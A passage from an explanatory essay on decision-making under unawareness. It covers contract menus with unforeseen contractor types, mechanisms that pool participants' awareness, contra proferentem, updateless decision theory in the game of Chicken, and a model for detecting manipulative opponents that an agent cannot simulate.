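The quick contractor's rent is the difference in cost per metre, 2, times the length of the slow contractor's wall, so the buyer can reduce it by asking the slow contractor for a shorter wall. Cutting that wall from 8 metres to 7 loses her 1 if the contractor is slow and saves her 2 if he is quick. Cutting it to 6 would lose her another 3 and save only another 2, so she stops at 7. She offers a choice of 7 metres for 28 or 9 metres for 32, and the quick contractor makes a profit of 14 on the longer wall.

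### A costlier kind of contractor

Some contractors would have to rent a digger for this job, which brings their cost to 6 per metre. The homeowner has never thought of this. Neither of her contracts would cover that cost, so these contractors turn both down.

Suppose somebody tells her about diggers before she makes her offers, and she considers all three kinds of contractor equally likely. She adds a third contract, and she has to pay more on the other two because the cheaper contractors could now pretend to need a digger.

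| Cost per metre | Old menu | His profit | Her gain | New menu | His profit | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 metres for 32 | 14 | 67 | 9 metres for 42 | 24 | 57 |
| 4 | 7 metres for 28 | 0 | 63 | 7 metres for 38 | 10 | 53 |
| 6 | He refuses both | 0 | 0 | 5 metres for 30 | 0 | 45 |

The first two walls stay the same length because the news hasn't changed the odds between quick and slow crews.

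All three kinds of contractor have a reason to tell her. The quick and slow ones each gain 10, since the existence of a costlier kind makes them look better. The one who needs a digger gets the work, and his profit is zero here only because the numbers are round. Francetich and Schipper set costs slightly below whole numbers and payments at whole numbers, so every contractor she hires earns at least a little. Because all three would tell her, she can't infer from the disclosure which kind she is dealing with.

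The homeowner is awareness-growth exploitable in the same way as Alice. When a quick or slow contractor tells her about diggers, she ends up 10 worse off than if she had kept her old menu. But her average gain over all three kinds of contractor rises from about 43 to about 52. A closed-minded homeowner would avoid overpaying the first two kinds but would never get a wall from the third.

How much she changes the menu depends on the prior she thinks she should have had. Buying a single metre from the contractor with the digger is worth 13 to her but adds 2 to what she must pay either of the others, so it is worthwhile only if she gives his kind a probability above 2/15, or about 13%. Below that, an open-minded homeowner doesn't change her menu, and nobody gains by mentioning diggers.

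The quick contractor would make the same extra 10 if no contractor had ever needed a digger. Francetich and Schipper don't consider this case, because their contractor can name only costs that are really possible. A contractor who made up the digger cost would only have to tell the buyer that contractors with that cost exist. He would not have to lie about himself, so she could not refute the claim by finding out what he pays. If she believed him enough to adopt the new menu, she would overpay by 10 on every wall, and there would be no third kind of contractor to make up for it.

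### When a cheap contractor prefers not to mention it

With more than three levels of cost, telling the buyer about high-cost contractors doesn't always help the low-cost ones. Francetich and Schipper's example has five levels, from about 1 to about 5 per unit, and the buyer is unaware only of the highest. If nobody tells her about it, the lowest-cost contractor makes 278.98. Nearly all of this is information rent, which grows with the amount she buys under each of the contracts meant for costlier contractors (95, 93 and 90 units).

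If the cheapest contractor does tell the buyer, she may wonder which kinds of contractor would have told her. Suppose she concludes that only the two most expensive kinds would, and that the fifth kind is much rarer than the fourth. She then drops the contracts meant for the three cheapest kinds, offers the fourth kind a contract for 92 units, and offers the fifth kind a contract for one unit. The cheapest contractor's best choice is the contract for 92 units, on which he makes 277.92, very slightly less than he would have made by keeping quiet.

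With three cost levels, the cheapest contractor might have the same worry, but it disappears if he reasons far enough. The middle contractor gains by speaking, whatever the buyer infers, so the buyer can't conclude that only the most expensive kind would speak. Once the cheapest contractor realises this, he speaks too. However many levels there are, the kinds the buyer was unaware of always speak, because otherwise they get no work.

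### Nobody mentions a cheaper kind

Now suppose the homeowner knows about slow crews and diggers but has never thought of quick crews. If she considers the two kinds she knows equally likely, she offers a choice of two contracts, 8 metres for 44 or 6 metres for 36. A quick contractor takes the first contract, spends 16 and makes a profit of 28.

If he told her that quick crews exist, she would again ask who gains by saying so. The slow contractor and the one with the digger would not gain, since a buyer who has heard of quick crews buys less from them. She would conclude that he is quick and offer him 9 metres for 18, which leaves him nothing. So neither he nor the others tell her. Francetich and Schipper prove that, for any number of cost levels, no contractor tells a buyer about cheaper kinds if those are the only kinds she is unaware of.

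Unravelling can't help the buyer, because she doesn't know there is anything to disclose. She may suspect she is missing something, but Francetich and Schipper acknowledge that their buyer has no way to act on that suspicion. They add that regulators and chief executives often have to explain exactly what they took into account, and that legislators seldom grant money for unspecified purposes.

### Pooling what the participants know

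A buyer who can choose the rules of the transaction has more options. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Kym Pram and Schipper choose rules to reach an efficient outcome. This is the outcome with the highest total value to everyone involved, judged using everything that any participant is aware of.

An ordinary auction doesn't achieve this. In one of their examples, two people bid for an object, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The first bidder is fully aware and values the object at 2. The second is unaware of something about the object and values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she were fully aware. The first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he had told her what she was unaware of, she would have outbid him and he would have gained nothing. He therefore keeps quiet, and the object doesn't go to the bidder who would value it most under full awareness.

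Pram and Schipper's mechanism lets people revise their reports before anything is decided:

1. Each participant reports an itemised list of costs or values, rather than a single number.
2. A mediator combines the items from all the lists and tells everybody what they are.
3. Each participant adds figures for the items they had left out, without changing the figures they have already given.
4. When nobody has anything to add, the mediator chooses the efficient outcome according to the final lists.

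For example, one builder lists item a at 23 and item b at 41, a total of 64. Another lists b at 38 and c at 29, a total of 67. The mediator tells both that the job involves a, b and c. The first builder, who had not thought of c, adds 16 for it, raising his total to 80. An item might be the chance of finding an unexploded bomb when digging near a railway station. Telling someone that they "may or may not" find a bomb rules nothing out, so it conveys no information in the usual sense, but it can change their estimate a great deal.

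Two kinds of payment give people a reason to take part honestly. One, standard in economics, makes each participant's payment depend on how the outcome affects the others, so that nobody gains by misreporting a figure. The other rewards a participant who is the only one whose first report included everything that ends up on the combined list. This reward covers the most that the participant could have lost by speaking up. In the auction example, the reward is 1. The second bidder gets the object, pays 2 for it and gives the first bidder another 1. The first bidder comes out 1 ahead, the same as if he had kept quiet, so he has no reason to hide what he knows.

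The other participants pay for the reward, so it adds nothing to the total bill. Pram and Schipper prove that one version of the mechanism never runs a deficit, and conclude that unforeseen contingencies need not excuse going over budget.

Someone can still regret taking part. In another of their examples, a bidder expects to lose the auction and pay nothing. Her rival then makes her aware of something that raises her value for the object to 2 and lowers his. She now wins, but she pays 1 for the object and pays the rival 2 for telling her, which leaves her 1 worse off than if she had stayed away. Anyone who suspects that others know more may therefore refuse to join. Pram and Schipper compare taking part to enlisting in an army, where recruits can't foresee what they will experience and deserters have often faced execution. So a mechanism that protects people from unawareness can itself require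 them to commit before they are fully aware, and to keep that commitment afterwards.

For procurement, they propose a version without this drawback. Sellers go through the same rounds of listing and elaborating. The lowest bidder then gets the job, and the buyer pays him the second-lowest bid. She also pays any reward for raising awareness. No seller can lose by taking part, even one who learns along the way that the others knew more. In 2024 the US Department of Defense and two other federal agencies proposed banning reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price, for complex construction work. The usual objection to these auctions is that they give the buyer no chance to learn from the sellers.

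The designer doesn't have to know in advance which items might turn up. She can't describe the outcome for every possible list, but she can promise to choose the efficient outcome given the final reports, and a court could check that she did. However, participants must be able to put a figure on a new item as soon as they hear of it, which Pram and Schipper acknowledge may take real investigation. To set the reward, the designer also has to know the range of figures that participants might have reported. The mechanism doesn't aim to get her the lowest price, which Pram and Schipper leave as an open problem.

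The mechanism handles withheld possibilities well if at least one participant knows of them. The proof doesn't cover invented possibilities, because it assumes that participants can report less awareness than they have but never more. Pram and Schipper do consider people who raise irrelevant events to earn the reward. Such events don't affect who gets the job, and a modified mechanism ignores them when calculating payments.

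But an invented event can affect who gets the job. Suppose one builder's true cost is 64 and his rival's is 70. The cheaper builder should win and receive 70. The rival instead makes up a story about a bomb and claims he can deal with it at no extra cost. The cheaper builder believes the story, honestly adds 10 to his list, and bids 74. The rival wins with 70, and the buyer pays him 74, possibly with a reward for mentioning the bomb. A rule against irrelevant events might not exclude the story, since it changed the result.

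Somebody would have to check whether there was a bomb. Pram and Schipper describe a scheme by Herweg and Schmidt (2020) in which sellers report flaws in a buyer's design and an industry expert verifies what it would cost to fix them. This should keep sellers from inventing flaws as well as get them to reveal hidden ones. Francetich and Schipper point out that the scheme works only if people can verify the flaws afterwards, and that in practice the parties often still disagree.

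### Going back to one expert several times

A buyer may have only one person to ask. Evan Piermont's *Iterated revelation* (2024) concerns a decision maker who wants an expert to reveal new aspects of a problem. As Pram and Schipper summarise it, the expert decides in each of a series of rounds whether to mention another contingency. The decision maker then proposes a new contract that takes it into account, and the expert can accept or reject the contract. Piermont shows that this process allows efficient outcomes.

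In the example of the wall, a contractor who needed a digger could turn down the homeowner's first offers, explain why, and wait for a better one. The homeowner would not have to guess in advance what he might tell her, but she would have to be able to judge each contingency once he named it. If she instead makes a single menu of offers, she learns of a missing kind of cost only if someone tells her about it beforehand.

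The rounds give an expert a reason to share what he knows, but they don't by themselves test whether it is true. A contractor who doesn't need a digger could also reject the first offers and ask for more. Several bidders would help, unless they all gain from the same false claim. In the homeowner's case they might, since the quick and the slow contractor both profit when she believes the job might need a digger.

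### Reading the contract against its author

Courts have a simpler tool, which they apply after the parties have signed. Under *contra proferentem*, if a term is ambiguous, a court prefers the reading that is worse for the party who supplied it. Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* states a version that applies when doubts remain after ordinary interpretation. This version covers standard forms and can also apply to a contract that one side drafted for a single deal.

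In *Object-based unawareness*, Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung offer a justification for the rule. They build a model that separates what a person is unaware of from what she merely doesn't know, and apply it to ambiguous contracts.

Suppose a contractor writes that his price "excludes obstructions". The homeowner thinks of tree roots, which would cost her 1 to remove. The contractor knows that there may also be bedrock, which would cost her 12 and which she has never thought of. If a court would read the clause his way, he does best to leave it vague. If the court would read it against him, he has to pay to remove any bedrock himself unless he names it in the contract, and naming it makes her aware of it. In that case she can also sign with less worry about what she may have missed, because he pays for whatever the clause leaves unclear.

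By the time of the dispute, somebody has hit bedrock, so everyone is aware of it. The court only has to decide whether the clause is ambiguous and who wrote it, not whether the contractor concealed anything.

The rule applies only where the wording is ambiguous. An insurance contract that lists the losses it covers and leaves one out may be clear, and then the rule doesn't help the buyer. The rule also doesn't protect her from an invented risk, because a contractor who makes up a danger and charges extra for it will want to describe it plainly, leaving no ambiguity for a court to resolve.

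Courts have also had trouble explaining why they read contracts this way. David Horton reports in *Flipping the Script* that American states were beginning to abandon the strict version of the rule after sustained criticism from academics. Some courts had refused to let customers sue as a group over a company's standard form, because the form was ambiguous and the courts would need outside evidence to interpret it for each customer. Relying on outside evidence is hard on a customer who was unaware of the risk, because the company may be able to show what it meant by a clause, but she can't show that she understood it differently if she had never thought about the risk.

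## Proposals to disregard some newly raised possibilities

A court that interprets a contract against the party that wrote it can act only after the parties have signed it. An agent that wants protection earlier might decide in advance to disregard some new possibilities. It could admit only hypotheses that fit the evidence better than its old ones, or give less weight to those that would have too much influence on its actions. It could also consider who raised the possibility, or who would profit if it revised its policy. The game of Chicken is a hard test for such rules, because Alice sees the same dare whether the other driver is exploiting her or will never swerve.

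### Keeping the old policy

A closed-minded Alice always dares, so nobody can exploit her, but she loses an average of 10p in crashes with crazy types, where p is their share of the drivers she might meet. Always daring is better than yielding if p is below 1/10, but not otherwise.

If Alice learns that the act her plan prescribes is impossible, she can follow the nearest policy she can still carry out. Macé and colleagues also suggest that she become open-minded when this happens, but a counterparty could exploit that. Suppose Alice plans to accelerate if the other driver dares, and she then learns that her car has a speed limiter. If this makes her reconsider everything, including crazy drivers, then with p at 0.2 she will yield. A normal driver who can fit a limiter to her car, or persuade her that it has one, can therefore make her yield even though she is otherwise closed-minded. Following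 the nearest policy is safer here, because driving straight on as fast as the limiter allows is close to what she planned. In other cases it may be unclear which policy is nearest, and Macé and colleagues don't choose a measure.

### Revising unless somebody could exploit the revision

Macé and colleagues also define a compromise called unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU). An agent that follows it revises its policy like any other open-minded agent, unless the revision would make the agent awareness-growth exploitable. In that case, it accepts only the policies it would have accepted before its awareness grew.

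In Chicken, this rule forbids Alice from yielding because a normal driver could exploit her if she did. When p is 0.2, she loses 2 on average by following the rule, but would lose 1 by yielding.

The rule does not depend on how much the agent gives up to avoid exploitation. Suppose 99 of every 100 drivers are crazy. Over 100 encounters, Alice would lose 100 by always yielding and 990 by always daring. Under UE-OMU she would still dare, because the one normal driver could exploit her if she yielded. She would crash 99 times to avoid losing 1 to him. This example supports Macé and colleagues in rejecting the rule.

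The homeowner who learns about diggers has the same problem. The quick contractor would profit from her new menu, so UE-OMU makes her keep the old one, even though the new one is better for her on average.

A counterparty can even use the rule to block a revision that would hurt him. Suppose the owner asks $95 from the buyer who has heard of a possible lawsuit and now values the $100 share at $90. The buyer should refuse. The owner then remarks that some rival bidders talk about lawsuits only when they know that none is coming. Against such a rival, a buyer who refuses misses a gain of $5. Refusing counts as exploitable under UE-OMU because such a rival could exist, even if such rivals are extremely rare, so the buyer returns to the old policy of paying up to $100.

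Kokotajlo has suggested a more flexible safeguard. The agent would use a classifier to detect whether an imagined situation amounts to being exploited, and would avoid acts that trigger it. The agent could improve the classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, as long as it also applied the classifier to that reasoning, so that nobody could persuade it to drop its defences. One critic replied that this protects the agent only from opponents who respond to its policy. Kokotajlo agreed that some opponents might already have committed to harming anyone who resists, and that the agent would then be unexploited but "still be very unhappy". In Chicken, those opponents are the crazy types, and Alice crashes into them if her classifier treats yielding to a dare as exploitation. If it doesn't, normal drivers can exploit her.

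### Ignoring what the counterparty brings up

Alice could instead ignore any possibility that the other driver prompts her to consider. But she thinks of crazy drivers because somebody dares, and normal and crazy drivers dare in exactly the same way. If she ignores the idea when a normal driver is trying to exploit her, she also ignores it when the driver really is crazy. She then always dares, and again loses 10p on average.

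This filter never helps her by her own estimate of p. If she puts p below 1/10, she would already dare under the ordinary open-minded rule. If she puts it higher, the filter makes her dare when she thinks yielding is better. She gains from the filter only if her estimate is too high, so it is a precaution against her own judgement of unfamiliar ideas.

Disregarding a newly raised possibility can be a sensible precaution where ignoring a true warning does little harm. In the insurance example, ignoring the larger loss cost the buyer the equivalent of only 6 in certain wealth, while assigning it a 75% probability cost her 663. Ignoring a warning is more dangerous for Alice, because someone may really be driving straight at her.

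The open-minded rule already keeps the dare out of Alice's prior, which is part of what the filter is meant to do. She takes from the dare only the idea that crazy drivers exist, and that idea isn't false just because a normal driver wanted her to have it.

A counterparty can also disguise the source. If Alice listens to bystanders, a normal driver can pay one to mention crazy drivers. And if she sees something odd and works out an explanation herself, it isn't obvious whose idea it is. She could avoid both problems by ignoring everything she thought of after the other driver appeared, but then she would be closed-minded for the whole encounter.

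Other proposals concern when an agent thinks about its opponent. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a rule against simulating the other side before committing. Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent might keep thinking in general but put off thinking about what exploitative opponents might do until it has found a good way of bargaining with them. This could stop an agent from giving in to a threat it had merely imagined, but it doesn't help Alice once she has seen the dare.

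### Daring back some of the time

Each of these rules makes Alice yield either to every dare or to none, and Macé and colleagues compare only policies of that kind. We can also use their payoffs to work out what happens if she responds to a dare by daring back with probability q and otherwise swerving.

This requires some payoffs for the normal driver. Let him get a if he dares and she swerves, b if he swerves, and −c if they crash. If he dares, he expects (1 − q)a − qc. He does better to swerve when this is less than b, which is true when

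q > (a − b)/(a + c).

If q is above this threshold, normal drivers swerve and Alice loses nothing to them. Crazy drivers dare anyway. Against them she loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if she dares back, which averages 1 + 9q. Her expected payoff over both types is therefore

−p(1 + 9q).

When p and q are both 0.2, this is −0.56. She gets −1 if she yields to every dare and −2 if she always dares. Daring back a fifth of the time is better than always yielding if p is below 1/2.8, or about 0.36.

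If the normal driver's payoffs mirror Alice's, so that a is 0, b is −1 and c is 10, the threshold for q is 1/10. The table shows Alice's expected payoff for several values of p.

| How often Alice dares back | Normal drivers | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Swerve | −0.50 | −2.00 | −4.00 | −6.00 |
| 20% of the time | Swerve | −0.14 | −0.56 | −1.12 | −1.68 |
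| 11% of the time | Swerve | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −1.19 |
| 5% of the time | Dare | −1.45 | −1.45 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| Never | Dare | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Always daring is far more than Alice needs to deter a normal driver. Daring just often enough to make him swerve protects her equally well against him and leads to far fewer crashes with crazy types. If q is only slightly above 1/10, randomising is better than yielding until p reaches about 0.53. Up to that point, she can do what is best by her prior and still be unexploitable. Beyond it, yielding is better, but it lets normal drivers exploit her again.

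Yudkowsky recommends a similar response in a bargaining game where two players can share $10 only if they agree how to split it. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player insists on $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average and has no reason to insist. Yudkowsky would still get $4 most of the time from a player who won't accept less than $6.

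To do this in Chicken, Alice must be willing to crash. If her draw is to dare back, she can infer that the other driver is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. When a commenter proposed this kind of response to Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents, Soto asked why anyone would go straight after learning that the other driver will. He thought they would have to value fairness or care about situations that didn't come about. An updateless Alice does care about such situations, which is also why she pays $100 after the coin has landed heads.

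The policy also works only if the other driver can foresee the odds but not the draw. If he can foresee the draw, he will dare whenever Alice is going to swerve and swerve whenever she is going to dare. With p and q at 0.2, she then loses 1.2 on average, which is worse than yielding every time.

Writers on prediction often rule out unpredictable draws by assumption. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a seller offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each and lets him buy at most one. She has already put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys, he finds the $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. The paper assumes she can predict the outcome of any randomising device he has. If he could choose a box by tossing a fair coin she couldn't predict, he would find the $3 at least half the time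 and gain at least 50 cents on average. Another of Soto's commenters pointed out that even an opponent with vastly more computing power couldn't predict a quantum source of randomness.

Normal drivers also have to know Alice's odds. Any who wrongly think that she always yields will dare, and if she dares back 20% of the time, she will lose an average of 2.8 to each of them. With p at 0.2, randomising is still better than yielding if fewer than about 20% of normal drivers make this mistake.

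A driver can also change his own threshold. If he pads his car so that he loses 2 instead of 10 in a crash, his threshold rises from 1/10 to 1/2, and he will dare against an Alice who dares 20% of the time. If every normal driver did this, she would lose 2.8 per encounter. So she has to know roughly how much the other driver would lose in a crash, as well as how much she would.

### Learning first and choosing what to use afterwards

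Soto argued in 2024 that Alice can't just learn everything and then decide which parts of it to use, because an agent faces a trade-off between learning and commitment. If its acts depend on a piece of information, it can fit them to the circumstances, but anyone who can predict its response or who controls the information can also influence them.

He illustrates the trade-off with a version of the coin game that uses the trillionth digit of π in place of the coin. An agent that expects to play has a reason not to learn whether the digit is odd or even, since it might then refuse to pay. But the digit might also be useful for something else. If the agent knew that the only other use would be answering a quiz show question, it could commit to working out the digit on the show and forgetting it afterwards. But an agent usually doesn't know in advance how a piece of information will be useful,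 or even what there is to learn.

Choosing which possibilities to take into account after learning about all of them leads to a regress. Suppose Alice examines the idea of crazy drivers, intending to ignore it if it seems to be a trick. Whether she ignores it then depends on what she finds, and a normal driver can predict that just as he can predict her swerving. If she ignores the idea whatever she finds, he can't take advantage of her examination, but examining it is pointless. She could add another procedure to decide when to trust the examination, but that procedure would have the same problem.

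In a more formal treatment, Soto represents each possible commitment by the set of facts the agent promises to ignore. With three facts there are eight such sets, from none of the facts to all three. An agent can't list facts it is unaware of, so it has to commit to a program that sorts them as they arrive. The program might reject anything that contains the word "dare", or it might run a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each item. The first, cruder program is easy to predict but discards useful information. The second has to process each item with that reasoning to judge it, so a counterparty may be able to influence what it passes on.

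One commenter thought designers should be able to build software that acts on a fact when doing so helps and otherwise behaves as if it didn't know the fact. Soto answered that no design could do this for every prior, though some might for particular priors. The regress therefore rules out a general filter, but not a rule that works well enough in a given environment.

An agent can safely let its acts depend on information if others gain nothing by exploiting the way it responds. Randomising in Chicken is an example. Alice chooses q by considering p and the payoffs, and a normal driver can predict her choice. This does her no harm, because his prediction gives him a reason to swerve.

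*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a case in which the agent can tell from the predictor's method whether to use some evidence. In the paper's version of the coin game, the predictor asks for $10 and the prize is $100. The coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If it sees 20 heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is 21/22.

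The agent should update on the practice tosses if and only if the predictor does. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those 20 heads, the agent should refuse to pay, because paying is worthwhile only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. But the predictor might instead base his payment on how likely the agent is to pay, averaged over all the practice tosses it could have seen. Being willing to pay after 20 heads then makes the $100 more likely after other sequences too, so the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it sees.

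This principle doesn't suggest a new filter for Chicken. The normal driver predicts what Alice will do after she has thought of crazy drivers, so she can't deter him by planning only for the case where she hasn't. If he instead predicted her from a description of her policy written before she had thought of them, he would swerve even if she would now yield, so she could revise her policy without losing anything to him.

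### Whether an updateless agent should fear information

Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. He was replying to Soto, whom he took to be describing such agents as afraid to learn. He made an exception for an opponent who specifically punishes the agent for having learned something, but he thought that such an opponent should lose by doing this, since otherwise the behaviour wouldn't be perverse.

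Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said he had caricatured it as "scared" for lay readers. Such an agent uses its prior to decide in advance whether a later action will depend on a later piece of information. But no rule for making this decision works well for every prior. Agents with different priors may decide differently and fail to coordinate, much as bargainers do when each insists on a different idea of fairness.

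They also disagreed about how far intelligence would help. Soto took Yudkowsky to expect that superintelligent agents would find ways to cooperate, and replied that some tasks get harder as the agents get smarter. The difficulty of beating a human at Go is fixed, but a copy of oneself gets stronger as one improves. Smarter bargainers can likewise find better ways to cheat as well as to cooperate. Soto granted that cooperation might improve faster than cheating, but regarded this as an additional assumption. He said he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would end up with beliefs that let them coordinate.

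In Chicken, the answer depends partly on p. If p is 0.2 and Alice can randomise, she can safely be aware of crazy drivers, because normal drivers gain nothing by daring. This is how Yudkowsky thinks things should go. If p is 0.6, her best policy is to yield, and a normal driver gains by prompting her to think of crazy types. He dares purely for his own benefit, so he isn't perverse in Yudkowsky's sense. Even so, given her prior, yielding is worth what she loses to him.

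Soto's point about different priors applies at both values. Two versions of Alice may agree on every fact they have observed but set p differently, one at 0.2 and the other at 0.6. Normal drivers will then swerve for one and dare against the other.

### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An agent could permanently bind itself to its current policy instead of filtering each new possibility. According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would do this only to save computation, because it distrusts its own later beliefs or preferences, or because of how others treat closed-minded agents.

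If Alice doesn't randomise in Chicken, the effects of computation and distrust are easy to calculate. Suppose she loses k in every encounter by reconsidering her policy. With p at 0.2, she loses 1 + k by reconsidering and yielding, and 2 by always daring, so she should refuse to reconsider if k is above 1. Now suppose she loses nothing by reconsidering, and believes that p should be 0.05, but expects somebody to talk her into raising it to 0.5. By her present beliefs, she would lose 1 by yielding and only 0.5 by always daring, so she again has a reason to bind herself, provided she is right to distrust her later opinion.

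Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers the objection that an agent will always rate its own prior above any alternative, because it uses that prior to judge them. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. An agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones without knowing what they will be, just as it can trust a better-informed friend. Demski also warns that an agent with a very broad early prior will probably modify itself because of its ignorance. The agents most inclined to disregard new possibilities may therefore have the least reason to trust their current priors.

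One participant in the debate over Soto's argument held that an agent should carry on as before if it knows of no specific harm from staying open-minded, because it would then be arbitrary to believe that staying open-minded is harmful on balance.

How others treat closed-minded agents is the condition that matters most for a counterparty, and *Understanding Trust* helps to explain when it applies. In 2024 Demski had found no proof that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is. Demski and colleagues now sketch one for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They call a world fair if an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification is matched with one that produces the same behaviour without it. In a fair world the two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

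The result is weaker for an agent that chooses one act at a time. Suppose such an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now and may end up with $5. It could gain by turning itself into an agent that plans both choices together. Demski and colleagues can therefore prove that an agent that chooses one act at a time wouldn't want to change itself only by assuming that such coordination problems don't arise.

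A normal driver who predicts Alice perfectly is fair in their sense, because he responds only to what she would do. A driver who can't predict her but can see whether she has locked her steering isn't fair, because even if two Alices were both certain to dare, he would swerve for the one with the locked wheel and dare against the other. Against such drivers, Alice has a reason to lock her wheel even if she would never have changed her mind.

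The proof assumes that the agent has a fixed prior, so it doesn't show that an open-minded agent in a fair world should leave its mind open. Suppose Alice currently favors always daring but would yield if she thought of crazy drivers. Choosing that policy now doesn't guarantee that she will always dare, because she may revise it later. Locking her steering would change what she does, so even a perfectly fair predictor would then treat her differently.

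Demski and colleagues want proofs that let an agent trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. They find their proof for agents that plan everything at once unsatisfying because such an agent hardly has to reason about its later self. An open-minded agent needs this kind of trust even more, because its later self may consider possibilities the agent can't yet describe.

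## Detecting an opponent one cannot model

An agent can protect itself by noticing that none of its existing hypotheses explains what it sees, and then no longer relying on them. Unlike the filters in the last section, which all apply to a hypothesis the agent has already heard, this doesn't require the agent to consider a new one. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, first posted in 2024. An IPOMDP (interactive partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of agents that reason about one another's beliefs. The ℵ (aleph) stands for the opponents that an agent's model leaves out.

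### Reasoning to different depths

Alon and colleagues rank agents by how many layers of reasoning they can manage. A level −1 agent only reacts to what happens. A level 0 agent works out what kind of level −1 agent it is facing, a level 1 agent works out what a level 0 agent believes, and so on. Each agent assumes its opponent is exactly one level below it.

An agent can't simulate a deeper opponent, because the opponent's reasoning contains a full model of the agent, and simulating that model would lead to paradoxes of self-reference. Alice could think of crazy drivers once something prompted her, but a level 0 agent can know that deeper players exist and still be unable to work out what they will do. A deeper player can predict how each of its own actions will change the shallower player's beliefs.

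The main experiment is a simulated ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver is at level 0 and knows of two kinds of sender. A random sender picks each offer at random. A threshold sender values a deal at the amount it keeps minus a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. It opens with an offer near zero and offers more after each refusal, until a higher offer would no longer benefit it. The receiver should therefore hold out against a threshold sender but accept any offer from a random one, because refusals don't affect what a random sender offers next.

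A level 1 sender takes advantage of this by opening with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. Bayes' rule doesn't help the receiver, because a random sender is equally likely to make any series of offers. There are 11 possible offers, so 12 offers of 0.1 have a probability of 1/11¹², the same as any other series of 12. The receiver expects an average of 0.5 per round and gets about 0.1.

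### The two tests

After every round, the receiver runs two tests on each type of sender it can model. The first asks whether the offers look typical of that type. If a type's actions are independent of one another, the receiver can compare frequencies. Let F(a) be the probability that the type takes action a, and F̂(a) the share of rounds in which the opponent actually took it. The behaviour is typical if, for every action,

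|F̂(a) − F(a)| ≤ δ · F(a),

where δ sets how much deviation the receiver tolerates.

This doesn't work for a threshold sender, whose offers depend on earlier refusals. For such senders, the receiver simulates 200 series of offers from the type and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive series shrink more than varied ones. The real series passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios, so a larger δ makes this version of the test stricter.

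The second test uses the total reward the receiver has earned. The receiver simulates its total reward against the type many times, and the type passes if the actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. A larger ω makes this test stricter too.

A type has to pass both tests in every round, and once it fails, the receiver never readmits it. If f is 1 for a type that is still possible and 0 for one that has failed, then after round t

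fₜ = fₜ₋₁ ∧ (typical behaviour ∧ typical reward),

where ∧ means "and". The alarm goes off when f is 0 for every type. Until then, the receiver acts on its ordinary beliefs.

A rough calculation shows how much the reward test restricts a sender posing as random. Over ten rounds, a truly random sender gives away 5 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the least a sender can give away in those ten rounds and still pass the test, and what it gains per round by giving exactly that much.

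| Reward test | Least given away in ten rounds | Gain per round, threshold 0.1 | Gain per round, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with every offer at 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| ω = 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| ω = 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

### The fallback policy and why it deters

When the alarm goes off, the receiver switches to a policy that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the opponent. In the ultimatum game this is the grim trigger, refusing every offer for the rest of the game. Alon and colleagues took the idea partly from Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), who modelled irritation between players of a repeated trust game in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent falls back on minimax, choosing the act whose worst possible result is best.

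Refusing everything also hurts the receiver, since even an offer of 0.1 is better than nothing. But a level 1 sender can simulate the receiver, including the alarm, so it knows it will earn nothing once the alarm goes off. Like Alice's policy of always daring, the threat works only if the receiver is bound to carry it out and the sender knows about it in advance. A sender that didn't know would set off the alarm by mistake, and both would earn nothing in the remaining rounds.

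In the simulations, level 1 senders still posed as random, but they varied their offers to pass the first test and offered more to pass the second. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

That ratio can fall without the receiver earning any more. Against the sender with the low threshold, most settings gave the receiver more than the 0.1 it got without the alarm, and the best setting doubled that amount. Against the sender with the high threshold, the receiver got less than 0.1 unless δ and ω were both at 0.1. This sender gains almost nothing from offers generous enough to look random, so it soon set off the alarm and ended the game. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence, which it is if the aim is to make deception unprofitable, but the receiver would have earned more by letting the sender exploit it. *Detecting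 and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, described the outcome as "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)".

### A bluff and a counter-bluff

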